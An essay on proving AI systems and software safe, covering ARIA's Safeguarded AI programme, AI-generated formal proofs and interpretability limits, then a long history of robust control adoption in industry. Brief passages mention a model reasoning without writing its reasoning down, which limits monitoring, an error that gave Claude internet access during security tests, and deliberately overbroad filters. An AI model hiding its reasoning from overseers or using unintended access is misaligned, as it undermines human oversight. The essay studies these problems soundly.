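In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. According to an early description in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to "develop the safety standards we need for transformational AI". ARIA planned to fund tools for writing models and proofs, AI systems trained to use them, and demonstrations in areas such as energy grids. It hoped successful demonstrations would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

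In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the plan to train specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

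Fast progress had also undermined ARIA's hopes for how companies would deploy AI. The programme was meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to general-purpose chat services, but according to the current version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make risky AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, which adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA now focuses on using AI to prove that software and hardware are secure, so most of the guarantees will cover what AI produces rather than what an AI might do.

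The early results are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now developing AI tools with companies. The University of Oxford (2025) announced another project, which aims to check AI that automates business processes.

ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from Android code to software for containing AI agents. The original call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), asked teams to work in eight-week cycles. In each cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent team spends a week trying to break it. ARIA wanted these attacks because a specification can be incomplete even if the proof is correct. The programme ends in late 2027.

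### Proofs about the AI itself

A gatekeeper checks what an AI does without examining how it decides. Researchers could instead try to extract the AI's decision procedure from its network and prove that the procedure is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this alternative but think it may be harder, because a decision procedure can be far more complex than the world it acts in. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

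Recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, supports their caution. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now favours research that can help safety work within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text look more promising, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. Mathematicians can prove some properties of networks directly, but certificates for image classifiers, for example, cover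 only small changes to a picture.

This difficulty also rules out some attractive specifications. A developer might want to prove that an assistant never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but would first need a reliable way to find out what the assistant believes. Its written reasoning may not be enough, since Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

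### From 27 person-years to a prompt

Until recently, the labour that proofs required was enough to deter most companies from using them. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do). ARIA's call for proposals puts the effort of verifying it at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than two lines per working day. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. But few companies could devote as much labour as seL4 took to a program of that size.

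AI has since taken over much of this labour. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). To accept the proof, mathematicians had to trust the checking program and confirm that the statement it had checked was the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to trust Claude or read the whole proof.

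Software is benefiting as well. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from Anthropic and a company called Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026) says the proofs ran to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 for each machine instruction in a typical program. They cover every input of up to 64 megabytes, far more cases than anyone could test. The report adds that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

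Proof still costs money, but a larger share of the money now goes to computing. ARIA expects each of its cybersecurity teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle, or up to £1.3 million a year.

### What cheap proofs leave undone

The set of all inputs up to 64 megabytes is enormous, but it takes only one sentence to describe. The specification was also easy to write, because programmers already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers converted these tests into formal statements that no input causes a crash. Nearly every program should meet that requirement, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard, which engineers had written long before.

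Most software has no such standard. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with programs that break the unwritten rules for how they should work. An online shop that refunds the same order twice has such a bug. It does not crash, so a proof that it never crashes would not reveal the problem. Someone first has to write down that each order can have only one refund.

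*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer had Claude write a formal model of one of the company's products. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news but note that it does not show the code is correct, because a proof applies only to its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the bottleneck.

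Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates give different results. For the water tank, an AI might well ask whether the water has to be drinkable. But people would still have to decide how much risk to accept and whose interests to count. Ammann plans research on how the people affected could take part in those decisions.

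Even in cybersecurity, where specifications are easiest to write, proofs do not cover much of the danger. ARIA's call for proposals estimates that only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that only exploit code. The rest involves methods such as deceiving employees or tampering with suppliers. ARIA also excludes badly configured systems, so its proofs would not have covered the error that gave Claude internet access during Anthropic's security tests.

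## Why some industries paid for robustness and others did not

The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) has twice asked members of its industry committee how much impact each control method has had in practice. In the 2018 survey, analysed in *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), 26 per cent of respondents said robust control had had a high impact, and 35 per cent said it had had little or none. By comparison, 91 per cent reported a high impact for PID and 62 per cent for MPC. Robust control had done worse in the earlier survey, IFAC's *Survey-Apr2015* (2015), which went to a smaller committee. Camacho reports that three of the 23 respondents saw a high impact and ten saw little or none.

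The 2018 answers depended on where people had worked:

| Background | Robust control: high impact | Robust control: low or none | MPC: high impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process industries (34 people) | 9% | 44% | 59% |
| Aerospace (14) | 36% | 14% | 64% |
| Automotive (10) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| All respondents (66) | 26% | 35% | 62% |

These percentages come from very few people. Only three people with a process background and five from aerospace gave robust control a high rating. If two of those five had rated it lower, the aerospace figure would have been 21 per cent. A total of 17 people gave a high rating, so at least eight of them had worked in none of the three industries.

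The committee had 77 members at the time. Samad (2018), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, counts 36 from industry and 37 from universities. IFAC's national organisations and technical committees had nominated many of the members, so they probably knew more about control research than most engineers do. A partial review of the answers found no clear difference between academics and people in industry.

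Members gave their opinion of each method's impact, which may be a poor guide to what companies use. Three of the process-industry respondents saw little or no impact even from MPC, although vendors had counted thousands of installations in process plants almost twenty years earlier. IFAC concluded that control researchers were "broadly unaware" of successes outside their own fields. Some uses are hard to see, such as the advanced methods that aircraft makers use to design and verify the PID loops in airliners. Several committee members knew of products whose makers had never publicised the advanced controllers inside them.

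Samad and colleagues report that since 2007 Seagate has shipped billions of disk-drive suspensions, the parts that hold the magnetic heads, with μ-synthesis as the main method of feedback control. Each drive has one suspension per head, so the number of drives is smaller, but it is still far larger than the production run of any rocket or satellite. Outsiders could easily have missed this, because the published experiments with μ-synthesis used test drives and gave little sign that anyone sold such controllers. Samad and colleagues do not say how much better these drives perform than drives with conventional controllers.

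### Eight explanations

The table compares eight possible reasons for declining a worst-case method with what happened in each industry.

| Possible reason | Cases that fit | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| It gave up too much performance | μ-analysis for clearing flight control laws | Satellites, whose pointing improved; Ariane 5, whose engineers found the method conservative but kept it |
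| It was too complex to design and maintain | Refineries; VEGA | Ordinary MPC, which is also complex but spread quickly |
| An existing method was good enough | Airliners; refineries; disc players | Telecommunications satellites, which already had working classical controllers |
| The people choosing the method would not pay for its failures | Image classifiers bought as a service | Refineries and aircraft makers, which pay heavily for accidents but mostly use other controllers |
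| Engineers could repair faults later | Refineries; image classifiers | Cars, which are expensive to recall but mostly have conventional controllers |
| Nobody could measure the uncertainty | Image classifiers; general-purpose AI assistants | Disc players, whose variation was easy to measure |
| No regulator required it | Image classifiers | Disk drives and satellites, whose makers adopted it anyway |
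| Tools and training were lacking | H-infinity control in most industries before 2010 | Ariane 5, which flew H-infinity control before then; robust image classifiers, which anyone can download |

With eight explanations and about ten cases, almost any combination of explanations can be made to fit, so cases that contradict an explanation are more informative than cases that match it. Because of these contradictions, no single explanation can account for every case, but some hold up better than others.

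### When the old method fell short

Conservatism alone seldom seems to have decided whether an industry adopted robust control, although it is the most familiar complaint about the method. It was most clearly decisive on its own in flight clearance, where a loose bound on μ could restrict an aircraft that was safe. Spacecraft engineers often gained performance from robust control. In ESA's project on large satellites, pointing error fell from 0.126 to 0.075 degrees even on satellites without a separate system for steering their antennas. Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle docked with the space station to within about 2 centimetres, compared with 8 or 9 for the Russian craft, though its optical sensors probably account for some of the difference.

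Each of these spacecraft posed a problem that classical control handled badly or only with much labour. According to Samad and colleagues, engineers turned to robust control for Rosetta only when traditional methods could not point the probe accurately enough with its large, flexible solar panels. Refineries had no comparable shortfall after they installed MPC. At one plant that Camacho describes, ordinary MPC cut the variation in a gas pressure by 30 per cent, and operators left the controls in automatic mode 84 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent. A robust version could only have reduced the variation and manual operation that remained.

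Many companies also have cheaper ways to improve their plants, so they have little reason to begin with min-max optimisation. One member of the IFAC committee commented that older techniques such as feedforward were still underused.

Complexity matters for similar reasons. In 2012, *Frequency-Domain Tuning of Fixed-Structure Control Systems* attributed the slow industrial adoption of H-infinity tools to their complexity, though Gahinet and Apkarian had an interest in this diagnosis because they were introducing software to fix the problem. MPC is also hard to understand, but refineries accepted its complexity because it could pay for itself within months, whereas no operator could show how much money a stability guarantee had earned.

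### Who pays, and who can make repairs

Samad and colleagues compare a chemical reactor with a car. The reactor's controller is unique, and the product may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, so the owner can afford to keep an engineer nearby to retune it. A car's controller may run in hundreds of thousands of cars, and correcting a fault can mean recalling them all.

Suppose a hidden fault in the furnace controller from the refinery example costs $200,000 when it appears, and engineers then fix it permanently. Over ten years, the refinery could suffer 17 such faults and still lose less than the $3.5 million that a 2-degree safety margin would cost. A carmaker that has to recall 200,000 cars at $100 each loses $20 million to a single fault. Downloadable software updates have since made some of these repairs much cheaper.

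This reasoning suggests that carmakers should have been among the keenest users of robust control, yet only one of the ten automotive respondents in 2018 gave it a high rating. Carmakers got assurance from testing instead. An account by Honeywell's Gregory Stewart, published by the IEEE Control Systems Society in 2014, describes engineers tuning engine controllers by hand for many months and testing vehicles through more than one season, in a process that took two to three years. A company that cannot easily repair its product needs more confidence before the sale, but testing can provide that confidence if the company can afford enough of it.

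Seagate had the same reason for caution and a better opportunity to use μ-synthesis, because it could measure many drives and build its uncertainty set from the results. In other applications, engineers often have to guess. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, a 2026 paper, says that designers still specify possible errors by hand or use margins that ignore the structure of the problem, which makes their results overly conservative. It proposes conformal prediction, which uses errors on past data to set a range that should contain a new case with a chosen probability. A measured set makes worst-case design less conservative, but engineers may still not need worst-case design, as the self-adjusting disc players showed.

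### What regulators ask for

Regulation led to worst-case calculation at nuclear reactors because Appendix K prescribed the calculation itself. Most safety rules leave the method open, including those for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Governments in Europe and the United States made it compulsory in new cars after studies for Europe estimated benefits of €2.80 to €4.40 for every euro spent. Manufacturers typically built the system from simple controllers with scheduled gains, then calibrated these through simulations and track tests. They had to fit a device that worked, but nobody required them to prove that it would work on every road surface.

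In aviation, certification can even discourage worst-case methods. Samad and colleagues say that airliners still fly on PID loops partly because of the time it takes to verify a new controller. A manufacturer that switched to an H-infinity controller would have to repeat the verification for a benefit that the authorities do not require.

Airbus took an algorithm based on robust control theory through certification for the A350, which entered service in January 2015. The algorithm estimates the condition of the actuators that move the control surfaces, so the aircraft can detect smaller faults sooner. Without it, Airbus would have had to reinforce the structure. Avoiding that saved weight and fuel, which made certification worth the expense.

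### Ship first, patch later

Ben Recht attributes the reluctance to use robust control partly to temperament. In *At least it's an ethos?* he contrasts AI researchers, who tinker and patch bugs as they appear, with control theorists, who put safety first and believe it always requires more mathematics. *Reticulating Splines* expands on this with the example of robots that learn in a simulator. Developers do not know quantities such as how slippery a floor will be, so they train a controller to do well on average over randomly chosen values, even though nobody knows the right distribution to draw them from.

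Developers can instead make the simulator search for conditions that make the robot fail. That is close to robust control, and Recht thinks people dislike the conservative behaviour it produces. Developers who take the software approach release the robot, see what goes wrong, add the failure to the simulator and retrain the robot. Recht remarks, with some irony, that this "drives the old control theorists mad" but has worked so far.

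Recht describes the two research communities well, but many industries that employ control engineers behave more like his software developers than his theorists. Refineries install a nominal controller and retune it. VEGA's engineers adjusted gains by hand and relied on a detailed simulator, even though a failure could destroy the rocket. Carmakers spend years testing and correcting. Recht writes in *At least it's an ethos?* that real robustness comes from engineering expertise, after years of simulation and pilot programmes. These cases support that claim better than the claim about conservatism.

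Some AI developers have accepted conservative behaviour. Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad and expected to narrow later. Google came closer to Recht's picture with Gmail's file classifier, which its engineers strengthened after researchers showed how to fool it.

For patching to work, an organisation has to notice the first failure, survive it and repair the cause before it happens again. Whether it can do this matters more than its culture. A refinery usually can, because alarms and shutdown systems limit the damage. A launch company loses the rocket and its payload in a failed launch. Anthropic could repair its chemical and biological classifiers quickly, but a gap in them lasted eleven months because nobody had noticed it.

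Spacecraft do not fit clearly into either group. The Rosetta repair that Apkarian and colleagues describe was a patch uploaded ten years after launch. But it had to work at the comet, with little opportunity for another attempt, so its designers wanted the patch itself to be robust.

### How methods spread

The sociologist Everett Rogers argued in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) that people adopt a new idea faster if it is clearly better than the old one, fits their existing practices, is easy to understand, and lets them try it on a small scale and see the results. MPC met most of these conditions in refineries, where a company could try it on one unit and measure the extra production.

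A worst-case guarantee has the same disadvantage as what Rogers, in later work, called preventive innovations, which require people to act now to avoid something that might never have happened anyway. If a robust controller runs for ten years without trouble, its owner cannot tell whether the ordinary controller would have done the same. Similarly, reactor owners could count the electricity that Appendix K stopped them from selling but could not observe the accidents it might have made less harmful.

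Rogers's theory also fits the success of structured H-infinity control, which keeps the layout that engineers already use. Apkarian and Noll note that until 2010 engineers had no software for optimising a PID controller with H-infinity methods and had to tune it instead. The theory fits the telecommunications satellites of the 1990s less well. Their makers adopted H-infinity control because they expected it to shorten development, although it was then difficult to use and unlike their previous practice.

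In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti described how American engineers took from 1918 to 1943 to turn pilots' opinions of how aircraft handled into specifications that a manufacturer could design for. Gain and phase margins later became accepted specifications too, so a supplier can show a customer that a controller meets them. There is no comparable agreement on an acceptable value of μ, which depends on the errors the engineer chose to include. This helps explain why VEGA's researchers expressed their H-infinity requirements in classical terms.

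Good ideas can also stay within one industry. In 1937 Winfried Oppelt, a German engineer, pointed out in a paper on flight control that aircraft, pressures and temperatures pose similar control problems. In an interview quoted in Åström's *Automatic Control Emerges*, he recalled that the paper remained unknown outside aeronautics because it appeared in a specialist journal. The 2018 survey suggests that something similar still happens, and that few people in the process industries know what spacecraft and disk-drive engineers have done.

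Methods may spread better through people than through papers. Samad and colleagues say that companies often transfer research best by hiring the people who did it. The Harrier project also depended on having theorists close by. But contact between researchers and industry has weakened in at least one place, the IEEE Control Systems Society, a leading professional body in the field. People from industry held most of its leadership posts in the 1960s, but none between 2011 and 2019.

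Teaching may add to the gap. IFAC's education group asked 31 academics and 12 people from industry what a student's only control course should include. The academics gave much more weight to frequency response, which engineers use to state H-infinity requirements. People in industry cared more about building models from real data. The industry sample is tiny, but most engineering students take at most one control course, which leaves little room for robust control in any case.

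### Taking the tool without the guarantee

Worst-case safety often had little influence on whether an industry adopted a robust method. In another IFAC survey, with about 80 respondents, cost reduction was among the top three aims for new products and services in seven of eight industries. It ranked first in aerospace, energy and the process industries, though only five respondents worked in aerospace. Samad and colleagues observe that control researchers rarely treat lower cost as an objective.

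Honeywell sold a stability guarantee mainly as a way to save time. Its OnRAMP software, released in 2011, designs MPC controllers for vehicle engines, which vary from unit to unit and change with age. The engineer moves a slider to make a response faster or slower, and the software chooses the controller's weights so that the loop passes the small-gain test for stability. A faster setting usually makes the loop respond more strongly to errors at some frequencies, so the test limits how aggressive the controller can be. The user never has to see the calculation. The guarantee covers a linear approximation of the engine, and engineers still have to test the real one. Stewart emphasises in the IEEE Control Systems Society collection that most users could develop a controller in a few weeks instead of several months, and one team took four days with a new engine.

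Richard Braatz, who helped prove that calculating μ exactly is NP-hard, writes in the same collection that the drug maker Merck cut process development times more than tenfold with an automated system from academia for monitoring and controlling crystallisation. He adds that the industry has used feedback controllers provably robust to large variations in how crystals form and grow. These are exceptions to the process industries' general lack of interest. However, Braatz works on such methods himself, and he does not say how much of the time saved came from proven robustness.

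Gahinet and Apkarian's software also let engineers largely ignore the worst-case mathematics. In their helicopter example, the engineer asks for margins of 5 decibels and 40 degrees, and the software turns this into a bound on μ that covers simultaneous errors at every input and output. Starting from an unstable loop, it tuned 21 numbers in 11 seconds. Gahinet and Apkarian considered the final score of 1.28 close enough to the target of 1. As in the VEGA study, the worst-case calculation gave the optimiser a useful target that the engineers did not insist on reaching.

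The French space agency's experience was similar. Pittet and colleagues call the use of H-infinity methods by non-experts "the definition of a successful transfer of technology". By that standard, a method succeeds when more people can use it, even if it makes no spacecraft safer.

Seagate's engineers used μ-synthesis for stability as well as performance, across huge numbers of drives they could not retune by hand. Ariane's engineers also wanted specific margins in the worst cases they had listed. But both teams gained better performance or cheaper development as well.

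Industries have been more willing to sacrifice performance or money for the guarantee itself when it was simple to state and easy to check. Flight control engineers give up some performance to keep 6 decibels of gain margin, which they can read from a plot, and refineries buy relief valves large enough for the worst fire they consider credible.
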